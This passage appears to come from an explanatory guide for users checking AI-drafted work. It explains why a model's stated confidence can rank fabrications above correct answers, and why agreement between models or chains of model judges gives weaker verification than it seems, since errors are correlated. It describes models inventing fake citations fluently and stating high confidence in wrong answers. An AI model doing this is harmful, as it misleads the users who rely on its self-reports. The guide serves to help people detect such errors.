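Moving the draft to a new session and presenting it as someone else's text takes little effort and may help a little. The new session has no record of the work, so the user also has to supply the log.

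### Why asking how sure the model is may not help

A user with twenty entries to check could start with the wrong ones by choosing those in which the model says it is least confident. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four models how sure they were of their answers and found higher stated confidence for fabrications than for correct answers.

The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen fabrication, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the fabrication had the higher confidence in 64% to 72% of comparisons, again counting ties as half.

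The models came from four families, but all were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the internal values a model learns in training). The paper gives no table or sample size for this test. The reversal also does not hold for every model, since the Apple model that Pandey and colleagues audited scored 0.471, too close to chance for reversing the signal to help. If the signal were reliably reversed, a user could check the most confident entries first.

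Larger models give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best at judging its own accuracy. Several scored worse than a baseline of random guesses with suitably calibrated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six companies' models in one of its test conditions. The models had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 120 of them (72%). A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 or more, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. Stated confidence may therefore be useful for some models, but a user would have to test it on entries already known to be true or false.

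A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' activations that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the pattern behind their stated confidence. Mason and Anand had some success separating answerable from unanswerable questions (AUC 0.757) using *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Entropy failed on citations because the models produced fake references more fluently than real ones, so Mason and Anand looked up the cited sources instead.

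They then estimated that checking 30% of the models' responses, chosen by entropy and citation lookup, would raise the share that were acceptable from 75.8% to 91.8%. Checking a random 30% would raise it to only about 83%, so choosing which responses to check roughly doubled the benefit. However, many commercial models do not provide the probabilities this method needs.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

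Using several models is a good way to collect possible errors. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the planted errors, while all the systems together caught 93. Schwartz may have benefited similarly from using three models on his physics paper. But this doesn't mean that an error is confirmed when two models report it.

Suppose that 30% of the possible errors in a draft are real, and that each of two models flags 70% of the real ones and 10% of the others. If one model flags an item, the probability that it is real is 75%. If both flag it and their mistakes are independent, the probability rises to about 95%. Now suppose that half of each model's false alarms come from a misconception that the other shares. The second model then repeats a false alarm with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the odds that an item flagged by both is real are

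(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.55) ≈ 3.8

or a probability of about 79%. Most of the benefit of the second opinion has gone.

Models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem. Choosing models from different companies may not solve it either, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one.

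If two models independently named the same obscure mistake in the same line, their agreement would be more convincing than agreement on a multiple-choice answer, because a model can invent almost any error but a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. But invented errors tend to be typical ones, such as using a mean in place of a median, and two models could easily both invent the same one.

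*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to consensus, finding that agreement works well when models' errors are only weakly correlated, because models then rarely agree on a wrong answer. But its analysis includes a "shared-error floor", the share of cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

Asking a second model to judge the first model's account has a related limit. Mason and Anand prove, under their assumptions, that a chain of judges gains no information if each receives only what the previous one passed on. The proof does not cover a judge that goes back to the original material. Given only the claim about the mean fare, a second model can assess whether it sounds plausible. If it also opens log entry 12, it can find that nobody computed a fare.
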